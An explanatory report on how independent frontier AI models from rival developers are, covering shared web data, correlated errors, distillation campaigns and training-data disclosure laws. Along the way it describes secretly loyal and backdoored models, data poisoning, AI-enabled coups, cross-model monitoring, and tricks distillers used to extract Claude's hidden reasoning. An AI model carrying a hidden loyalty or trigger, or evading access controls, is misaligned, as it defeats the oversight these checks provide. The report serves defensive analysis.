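# How independent are frontier AI models from different developers, and how can it be measured?

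## What does it mean for two AI models to be independent?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop them. Roughly, two models are independent if a problem in one gives no reason to expect the same problem in the other. Engineers have long wanted backup equipment to be independent, because a second pump is little use if the same flood stops both. Some writers on security now want the same for AI models, so that models from rival developers can check one another where armed force or other state power is at stake.

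In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI developers, each worth up to $200 million, according to Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* covers a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that directs US national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Whether the Pentagon is getting four independent models depends on what "independent" means.

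### The case for several developers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that autonomous weapons and AI staff could let someone seize a state without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, which is needed today. Whoever controlled the AI would then control the force. One way to gain that control is through a model with a secret loyalty. A 2026 conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that trained the model. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk.

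Militaries should get autonomous systems from several providers, so that no provider could gain control of enough systems for a coup by subverting its own. It is unclear how many providers this would take, because a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. Developers of similar capability could also deploy AI systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings. This stops working if one developer pulls far ahead, because its rivals' systems could no longer keep up with its own.

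Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. This could be extended to require approval from several models, each from a different developer, before any weapon fires. That would be the strictest use of the idea and the easiest to reason about. It would depend entirely on the models not failing together.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use a more everyday sense of independence. They suggest in a footnote that the government buy from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind so that staff can use different AIs to check each other's work. If an attacker compromises one developer, they reason, the other developers' models stay trustworthy. That follows when the attack stays inside one company, but not for another attack they describe, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text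 in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past R1's safety guardrails. Any other developer that collected the same repositories would have taken in the same text.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the work behind the conference paper, similarly advises governments to diversify purchases across vendors and to get evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems under test. The source of the tools matters because they can be attacked too. The agenda cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, in a classifier meant to screen for harmful content.

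### How developers make a model

To judge these schemes, we need some idea of where a model's behaviour comes from. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers write explicit instructions for ordinary software. A frontier model instead learns its behaviour from data, in stages.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called weights. A training program feeds it text, mostly from the web, and has it predict each next fragment. After every batch, the program adjusts the weights to make the fragments that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and programming languages, along with the web's common mistakes. From then on, the weights determine what the model does, but they contain no readable rule for approving or refusing.

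Fine-tuning is later training on smaller, chosen data, such as sample answers by experts or scores for good and bad replies. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and follows the developer's policies. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, which a company can skip by starting from another developer's model. This is easy with open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, because anyone can download their weights and build on them. The company may then sell the fine-tuned model under a new name.

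In distillation, a developer asks an existing model (the teacher) many questions and trains a new model (the student) on the answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's knowledge and style. Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so the teacher may well be a competitor's model.

A model's lineage is the set of earlier models it descends from, through copied weights or distillation, and it can pass on other traits as well as skills. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on innocuous data that the teacher produced, even though the data is unrelated to the trait. They say this works only when the teacher and student come from the same base model. So if one descendant of an open-weight base model has trained on another's outputs, reading those outputs would not rule out the transfer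 of a hidden trait.

### Separate origins and separate failures

Two models have independence of origin if they share no lineage and any overlap in their training data is within a stated limit. They have independence of failure if one model's error on a case does not make the other more likely to err on that case. People often speak as if independence of origin ensured independence of failure.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a study of AI in software security, treats independence as a property of pairs. The same checker may be independent of one model and closely tied to another, so it makes little sense to call a single model "independent". Independence also depends on how people use the pair. Ghanem notes that a human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and the same presumably applies to a model that sees another model's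 verdict first. Models with separate origins can also run inside the same software, with the same instructions and reference sources, and one malicious document in those sources could then mislead them all.

Models developed separately can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Software reliability researchers found this long before language models existed. Ghanem describes how Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had similar training and made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

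Two unrelated models can err together more often than they would if their errors were independent, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that each model gets a tenth of the hard cases wrong and every easy case right. Each model then errs on 1 case in 100 overall. If their errors were independent, both would err together on 1 case in 10,000. But the first model errs only on hard cases, so when it errs, the chance that the second also errs rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Both therefore err on 1 case in 1,000, which is ten times the rate under independence.

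Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models and found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate ones, even those with different architectures and providers. This is weaker evidence about unrelated models than the result from the 27 programs, since different providers may have trained on much of the same text.

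Models with a shared origin can still fail in different cases. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* includes work by Lamerton and Roger, who fine-tuned models of the open-weight Qwen-2.5 family to favour a particular principal under specific conditions. An unaltered model from the same base would not have this loyalty, so it could serve as a check in the cases where the altered model acts against its user, even though auditors who could only query the models failed to tell altered ones from ordinary ones.

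Deliberately diverse models can in principle err together even less often than independent ones, as Littlewood and Miller showed for conventional software in work that Ghanem cites. For example, two models could be fine-tuned from one base until the first errs only on night-time images and the second only on daytime ones. They would never err on the same image, whereas independent models occasionally would.

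That result takes deliberate effort, and related models without such treatment tend to behave alike. Kim and colleagues compared two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 97% of the time, compared with the third expected from random picking.

### What a vendor's name shows

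Separate ownership differs from both kinds of independence, and it is the only one of the three that a vendor's name shows directly. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, a second pair of models in the same study, were both wrong on about 22% of some 14,000 questions. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, differing on roughly four questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Agreement that close is reason to suspect that the models share an origin, though it doesn't prove it. A buyer who looked only at the two company names would have had no reason to suspect this.

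Davidson and colleagues warn buyers of the same gap. If several makers of military systems rely on AI from a single project, that project might still subvert everything they produce. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the systems to come from different manufacturers and the AI that designs and pilots them to come from different projects.

Formal standards have the same gap. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 requires an independent reviewing organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem argues that two organisations could meet all three conditions and still license the same model, fine-tune the same base model or train on the same public text. In Ghanem's breakdown of what two models can share, changing vendors addresses the developer's own training procedure and part of the lineage, but typically doesn't reduce the overlap in web data.

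Ownership still matters because an executive who has a secret loyalty trained into one company's models has no authority over a rival's training. If insiders are the main threat, as Davidson and colleagues believe, separate ownership is a real obstacle, at least until the rival builds on the first company's model or trains on its outputs. Separate ownership alone does nothing against poison in public web text. Even separate origins may not help much against honest mistakes on hard cases.

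### Three models and one decision

Suppose three models must all approve before a weapon fires, and each wrongly approves 1 case in 100. If they fail independently, all three will be wrong in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of cases, or one in a million. If instead a shared flaw makes all three wrongly approve the same 1 case in 200, that flaw alone causes 5,000 joint failures per million cases, 5,000 times as many. The models may also err together by chance on other cases, so the total could be higher.

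Testing each model on its own would not reveal the shared flaw, because each model still errs on 1 case in 100, though half of those errors now come from the flaw. Adding more models does not help if they have the flaw too. Four independent models would all err together on only 1 case in 100 million, but if all four have the flaw, that rate cannot fall below 1 in 200.

Running all three models on the same cases exposes the problem if the test cases resemble the real ones. In 10,000 such cases, the shared flaw would lead all three models to wrongly approve about 50. If the models were independent, there would almost certainly be no case that all three wrongly approved.

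This arithmetic assumes that cases arrive at random, which is roughly fair for ordinary mistakes but not for a backdoor, because the person who planted it chooses when to trigger it. If the trigger phrase never appears in testing, the measured joint failure rate is zero, yet every model with the backdoor will approve at once when the phrase is used. An auditor certifying the three models for security use would therefore need to know where they came from, even if their joint error rate was very low.

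## How much training data do rival developers share?

Frontier developers start from much of the same public text. Their final training sets are harder to compare because each developer filters and mixes that text differently and adds private data, and very few publish the result.

### Pretraining sources

The best-known common source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that anyone can download. Vu, Reeves and Wenger reviewed developers' papers for *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) and found that OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's PaLM and Microsoft's Phi families had all used parts of Common Crawl. GPT, Llama and PaLM had also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books.

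Companies used to name the sources of their training data. OpenAI listed Common Crawl, Wikipedia, two book collections and a set of web pages called WebText2 for GPT-3, but named none for GPT-4. Meta listed the sources for the first Llama model, then described the data for the second only as "a new mix of publicly available online data". Vu and colleagues found no specific training data named in papers on models published after 2023, and suspect that copyright lawsuits are the reason.

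For current models, we have only outlines of the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text and names only one dataset, Common Crawl. The rest comes from OpenAI's own web crawler, GPTBot, and from partners, users of products such as ChatGPT, other AI models and hired professionals. Anthropic's model training notice lists similar sources, including pages that its crawler, ClaudeBot, collects and third-party datasets. For Llama 4, Meta reported using public data, licensed data and information from its own products.

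OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, both follow robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to block crawlers. Neither will collect text from a site that blocks all AI crawlers, so the two companies' training data may have some of the same gaps as well as some of the same text.

Outsiders have learned more about the books in training data from lawsuits than from the companies. US court rulings from June 2025 describe both Anthropic and Meta downloading books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. This shows that two rivals got books from the same unadvertised source, though it doesn't prove that both trained released models on the same books. Even less is known about licensed archives. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and only IBM named its licensed data sources.

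Public code is another shared source of training data, and models seem to pick up its flaws. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack. The models differed little and made broadly the same errors. Ghanem attributes this to insecure patterns in the code they were trained on, but some of the overlap could also come from tasks that are hard for any programmer.

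### Overlap between open collections

Several groups have published whole collections of pretraining text, which researchers can compare directly. The simplest way is to look for identical documents, but small differences in formatting can hide a match. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compares C4, a cleaned set of Common Crawl pages, with mC4-en, which is about ten times the size and draws on a superset of the same crawl data. If mC4-en held all of C4, the shared documents would make up about 10% of mC4-en. The measured figure was 0.04%, probably because the text is formatted differently in the two collections.

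A better method is to look for near-duplicates. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) broke every document into overlapping runs of five characters. For a pair of documents, they estimated what fraction of the runs found in either one appeared in both, and they counted the pair as near-duplicates if that fraction was at least 0.8.

They applied this to open collections in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. The seven Arabic collections held 301 billion tokens after basic cleaning. Keeping only one copy from each set of near-duplicates left 178 billion, or 41% fewer. The same step removed 45% of the Turkish tokens and 42% of the Hindi tokens. Some of the deleted copies may have come from within a single collection, but 54 billion of the remaining Arabic tokens, or 30%, belonged to documents found in at least two collections.

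The share of duplicates varied widely between collections. About 94% of the documents in ArabicWeb24, which has its own Arabic-specific processing, remained after duplicates were removed, compared with 56% for the more general FineWeb-2. These figures depend partly on the order in which the program read the collections, because it kept only the first copy of each document it found.

Overlap can also come from copying. RedPajama is an open collection modelled on Meta's published recipe for the first Llama. Half of its unique documents came from C4, a dataset included in that recipe.

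Collections from unusual sources share little text with other collections. *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a crawl of German academic websites in which 88% of documents had no near match in any of three large German collections. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed text, much of it from outside the web. It shares less than 2% of pages with the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, a popular collection based on Common Crawl. A developer with private archives of this kind could have much text that its rivals lack.

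Nobody outside the companies can repeat these measurements for GPT-6 Astra and a Claude model. The comparison requires the training documents, or at least their web addresses or fingerprints. Knowing that two companies both used Common Crawl is not enough, because it contains many snapshots taken over the years and each company keeps only some of the pages.

### How filtering pulls the collections apart

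Two companies could plausibly start with the same crawl and train on largely different pages. Most web pages are of little use for training, so developers filter them, usually with a small model that scores each page for quality. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports a test of two popular filters, one from FineWeb-Edu and one from DCLM, on a single Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one filter rated as high quality, only 10% got that rating from both.

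Choices made before filtering also affect which pages end up in the training data. Web pages arrive as code, and a program called an extractor pulls out the readable text. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extractors on the same crawl and applied the same filtering steps to each output. Of the pages that survived filtering with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one.

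These differences make the collections distinguishable. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examines seven open collections, all from Common Crawl, and finds that a classifier can identify fairly reliably which one a passage came from. Frontier developers' collections may differ even more, since these developers can build filters that nobody else has. Beam's developers built two, which ranked documents better than the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters in tests described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

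Developers also mix their sources in different proportions. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that, among several mixtures tested, 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well. If a rival used 40% FineWeb-Edu and 60% DCLM, and the two collections had no pages in common, the overlap would be the sum of the smaller share for each collection, 40% + 40% = 80%. A fifth of each developer's training would have no counterpart in the other's, even though both held identical files.

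Private data should make developers' training sets differ even more. LawSnap (2026) describes a Stanford study which found that six leading developers all train on their users' conversations by default. Rivals have no direct access to those conversations.

How reassuring this is depends on the kind of failure. For ordinary mistakes, counting shared pages probably understates what two models have in common. A popular misconception appears on thousands of pages in different words, which a test for near-duplicates treats as unrelated, so two models can learn it from entirely different pages. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the output of different extractors scored about equally well on standard language tests, even though their training pages differed. This suggests that models learn similar things from different samples of the web, though equal scores don't show that they missed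 the same questions.

### Fine-tuning data and its suppliers

Fine-tuning data looks like a better source of independence, because Vu and colleagues found that developers typically keep theirs private. But some developers use public sets, and some of those were made with one company's model. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of the answers in OpenHermes 2.5, a public set of about a million instructions with sample answers. GPT-4 also graded the answers in UltraFeedback, a public set for teaching models which of several answers people would prefer. A model trained on either set picks up some of GPT-4's tendencies, even if its developer didn't deliberately distill GPT-4.

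This influence extends to pretraining data. The DCLM filter was trained to recognise good text using OpenHermes 2.5, which contains GPT-4 answers, and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It therefore favours web pages that read a bit like GPT-4's answers. The FineWeb-Edu filter was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3. If two developers used the same filter on different crawls, the same model would still have influenced both datasets. These links are documented for open datasets, but it isn't known how many frontier developers use either filter.

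Companies also buy fine-tuning data, sometimes from the same suppliers. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, then Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave the data supplier after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it. OpenAI had also been a customer. The departures show that the laboratories saw a risk in sharing a supplier with a rival, though they worried about leaked secrets rather than models that fail together.

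Developers that share a supplier don't necessarily share data, because the supplier may write new material for each client under an exclusive contract. But it can still use the same workers and guidelines. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* covers a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the supplier Surge AI, that lists websites workers should use or avoid while improving Claude's answers. If a supplier gave a similar list to workers on another company's project, both models would learn from answers with the same gaps. The leak contains no evidence that this happened.

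Some suppliers now sell training environments, which are simulated software where a model practises tasks and is scored automatically. A mistake in the scoring would reward the same bad shortcut in every model that practised there. Customers rarely say which environments they use. OpenAI says only that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, without naming the vendors.

### AI-written text on the web

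A developer that avoids rivals' models and shared suppliers will still pick up some of those models' output in its training data, because so much of the web is now AI-written. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI writes up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora.

Vu and colleagues modelled several companies that train on text from one another's models. Each company starts with some private data and a common pool of public data. At every update, it trains on part of its original data plus new web text from all the companies' models. Information that only one company had in its private data can then reach the others through the text its model puts online. In experiments with real language models, training on one another's text helped the models with concepts missing from their own data, but it could also make their performance on shared tasks more alike.

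Shared training data might explain some odd similarities between rival models' answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to models from many developers and scored how close the answers were in meaning. When asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or AI-written training data as possible causes, but could not test either because the companies keep their training details private.

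The similarity may also be less striking than it looks. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which are bound to differ more. A fairer comparison would use answers to the same request that express different ideas, since even two human copywriters advertising phone cases would overlap quite a bit.

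### Shared falsehoods, from training or from search

Propaganda provides a natural experiment on whether chatbots share sources. The Pravda network is about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. Few people read them, and some researchers think they are really aimed at AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots included those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral. All ten repeated some of the claims, and about a third of all their answers contained one.

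Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, which suggests that they found the articles through live search and repeated them, rather than learning the claims from training data. A model that had never been trained on the network's articles would do the same if its search engine returned the same page. NewsGuard's yearly figures fit this explanation. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as more of the leading chatbots gained live search, they went from declining 31% of NewsGuard's questions to declining none, and the share of answers with false claims rose from 18% to 35%.

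The size of the problem is also disputed. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about such claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Some of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or imitated someone trying to spread the claim, which may partly explain the difference.

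An operator who wants models to check one another can reduce shared errors from live search by switching it off or giving each model different sources, but neither step removes a falsehood already in the weights. To tell whether a falsehood came from search or training, a tester can ask the same questions with search disabled, or ask about claims that first appeared after the model's training data ends. The NewsGuard audit did neither, so while it is good evidence that products from different companies can fail together, it is weak evidence about what their models learned.

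The evidence that a small amount of text can matter in training is firmer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes from scratch on data that included a small number of planted documents. About 250 were enough to create a backdoor in every size they tried, even though the largest model, with 13 billion weights, was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

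This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. The experiment does not show whether a subtler behaviour, such as approving a particular person's orders, would take as few documents to implant, or whether it would work in a frontier model, which is far larger and gets much more fine-tuning.

Still, this result means that the same attack could affect two companies' models even if their training data overlaps little. If the companies shared only 10% of their pages, as with the two filters in *Nemotron-CC*, training sets of a billion pages would have 100 million pages in common, more than enough to include 250 planted documents. The attack depends on whether those particular documents got through both companies' filters, which the overlap percentage doesn't measure. Different filters do help if one of them removes the planted documents.

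### What disclosure rules reveal

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about their data.

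The EU summaries are the more informative of the two. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states two facts that bear directly on independence: the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, and some of its synthetic data came from third-party models, which OpenAI does not name. The template asks for the main web domains crawled, but OpenAI gives types, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals".

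The other companies are no more specific. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the summaries, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider has said which websites it crawls. It adds that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude, and that Anthropic's public summary has no information about scraped domains. Reddit had licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI in 2024. Outsiders may well suspect that all three companies trained on the same comments, but they can't check this from the summaries. On the scoreboard in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ on both grades, and the summary for Claude Opus 5.5 is among 16 still under evaluation.

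Under AB 2013, companies have published even less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says that its data comes from public sources, partners, users and trainers, that some is synthetic, and that the datasets contain "trillions of tokens". Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic and its peers aren't taking the law seriously. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so vague disclosures may become the norm. xAI has challenged the law in court. According to the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, one of xAI's complaints is that the law never defines "datasets" or "data point".

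In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues scored each company before most of these documents appeared. The average score across all topics was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the lowest-scoring topics. They asked 12 questions about how each company acquired its data and five about the data itself, such as its size and mix of languages.

| Company | Score on acquiring data | Score on the data itself |
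|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

Measuring how much training data two companies share requires both to disclose their data, and only IBM comes close to doing so in this table. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed even how much its training data overlaps with the public tests used to evaluate its model.

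Technical difficulty is only a small part of the obstacle to measuring this overlap. Alrashed and Orabona reduced each document to a fingerprint of 112 numbers before comparing it with others. An auditor who received these fingerprints from two developers, along with how heavily each had used its documents, could estimate the overlap without reading the text. Neither law requires anything like this. Ghanem proposes that developers disclose the overlap between their collections. Ghanem also suggests a test that needs less cooperation, which is to place harmless marker texts in public sources and see which models have learned them. This would show whether two developers had drawn on the same source, but not how much else they shared.

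According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the law exempts AI systems focused on security, aircraft operation and national defence, so it will help buyers of military systems less than buyers of the systems it covers.

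## How far are models trained on or built from a rival's model?

Many developers train their models on answers from rivals' models, and some products are another company's open-weight model under a new name. Both practices link two models more directly than training on the same web pages does, because one model's answers or weights go into the other. The best-documented cases are Chinese companies that trained on American models, mainly Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. American developers also train on rivals' models, but much less is known about how often.

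### What a student model can copy

In distillation, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it in 2015, a student model learns from a teacher model's full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives "approve" a 70% chance and "refuse" 30%, the student is trained on both numbers. Outsiders can't do this with a rival's commercial model. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the interfaces companies sell access to don't expose the necessary information. Outsiders see only the model's text output, so they collect many answers and train on those.

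Some developers collect a rival model's answers themselves. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi saved its own users' coding sessions, replayed them through Claude and kept Claude's responses as training data. A developer can also obtain Claude's answers without querying Claude. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through an intermediary.

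Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it replies, are more useful to a student model than answers alone because they also show how to reach the answer. Developers therefore hide or summarise them, and distillers look for ways round this. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible reply. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, received a coded reference to Claude's hidden reasoning, then opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

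Some distillers train on a reconstruction of a model's reasoning instead of the original. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes DeepSeek giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have produced it. A student model trained on this output learns a plausible version of the reasoning, which may differ from the reasoning Claude used.

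A rival's model can also serve as a grader. The model being trained writes its own answers, the rival's model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of a modern model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Interconnects points out that a model has to do this practice itself, so a developer can't replace it with copied text. But if a rival's model grades the practice, its judgements still influence what the new model learns. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data.

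If models are meant to check each other, using one to grade another during training could be worse than training the second on the first's answers. Suppose Claude tends to accept a certain kind of bad argument. A student model graded by Claude earns a reward whenever it makes such an argument, so it learns to make more of them. Claude would then be especially poor at checking that student. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect for the models in these cases.

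### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic made its first detailed accusation, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

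MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Interconnects expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. The other two shares were more serious because, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model, held about 20 billion.

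The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million and called it the largest distillation attack it had measured. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At Interconnects' rate, 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though Alibaba would probably have discarded many of them before training.

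Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that names six companies and lists models that each had drawn on. The table combines these lists with Anthropic's counts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Source models' developers, according to the advisory |
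|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million (May to July) | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| MiniMax | 13 million | accused, no count | Anthropic, Google |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | Anthropic and OpenAI among them |
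| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | not named |
| SenseTime | not accused | accused, no count | not named |
| StepFun | not accused | not accused | Anthropic, OpenAI |

If the advisory is right, all six companies it names trained on Claude. Their models could then resemble one another even if none of the six used another's work. Someone who used Kimi, Qwen and GLM (Zhipu's model) to check each other would have three vendors and three sets of weights, but all three would have been trained partly on Claude.

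### How good the evidence is

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and also has a political interest. It supports US export controls on advanced chips, and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. It hasn't published the underlying logs. SCSP's report, though sympathetic to the accusers, labels the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

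Anthropic says it identified the companies by matching internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. In Moonshot's case, details attached to the requests also matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is decent evidence about who was using Claude, but weaker evidence about what they did with the answers, because a company that receives requests can't usually see how its replies are used. SenseTime is an exception because, according to Anthropic, it used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs, so Anthropic's records of Claude's use would show part of the training.

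The exchange counts also mix different activities. Zhipu used most of its about 3 million exchanges over ten days to clean up text it had already extracted. Over another ten days, Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude to get answers for its customers. It saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. So the totals are a poor guide to how much of Claude ended up in any one model.

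The advisory's dates are a more basic problem. It says that DeepSeek drew on twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The twelve include Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September, so DeepSeek couldn't have used those three to train any model by mid-2025. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1.

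The agencies most likely described several campaigns as one. DeepSeek kept updating both models, releasing V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 that December, so the later American models could have helped to train the later versions. If so, the period given in the advisory is wrong. MiniMax's entry has a similar problem, because it includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released about three weeks after MiniMax released M2. The distillation may still have happened, but these mistakes make the advisory too unreliable for an auditor who needs to know which version of one model was distilled from which version of another.

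The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also about timing. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

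Fable 5 had in fact launched on 9 June, which makes the gap about five weeks. That is far too short to build a frontier model from nothing, but long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished one on another model's answers, so both sides could be partly right. The public evidence for the accusation is thin, though. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence, some of whom credited K3's technical innovations. The advisory repeats the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable data, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot from the same month describes requests that went mostly to its Opus models and doesn't mention Fable.

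China's commerce ministry also replied, in a statement on 9 September (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, but didn't deny that Chinese companies distil American models. It said that companies everywhere, including American ones, commonly use distillation, and that some US firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models.

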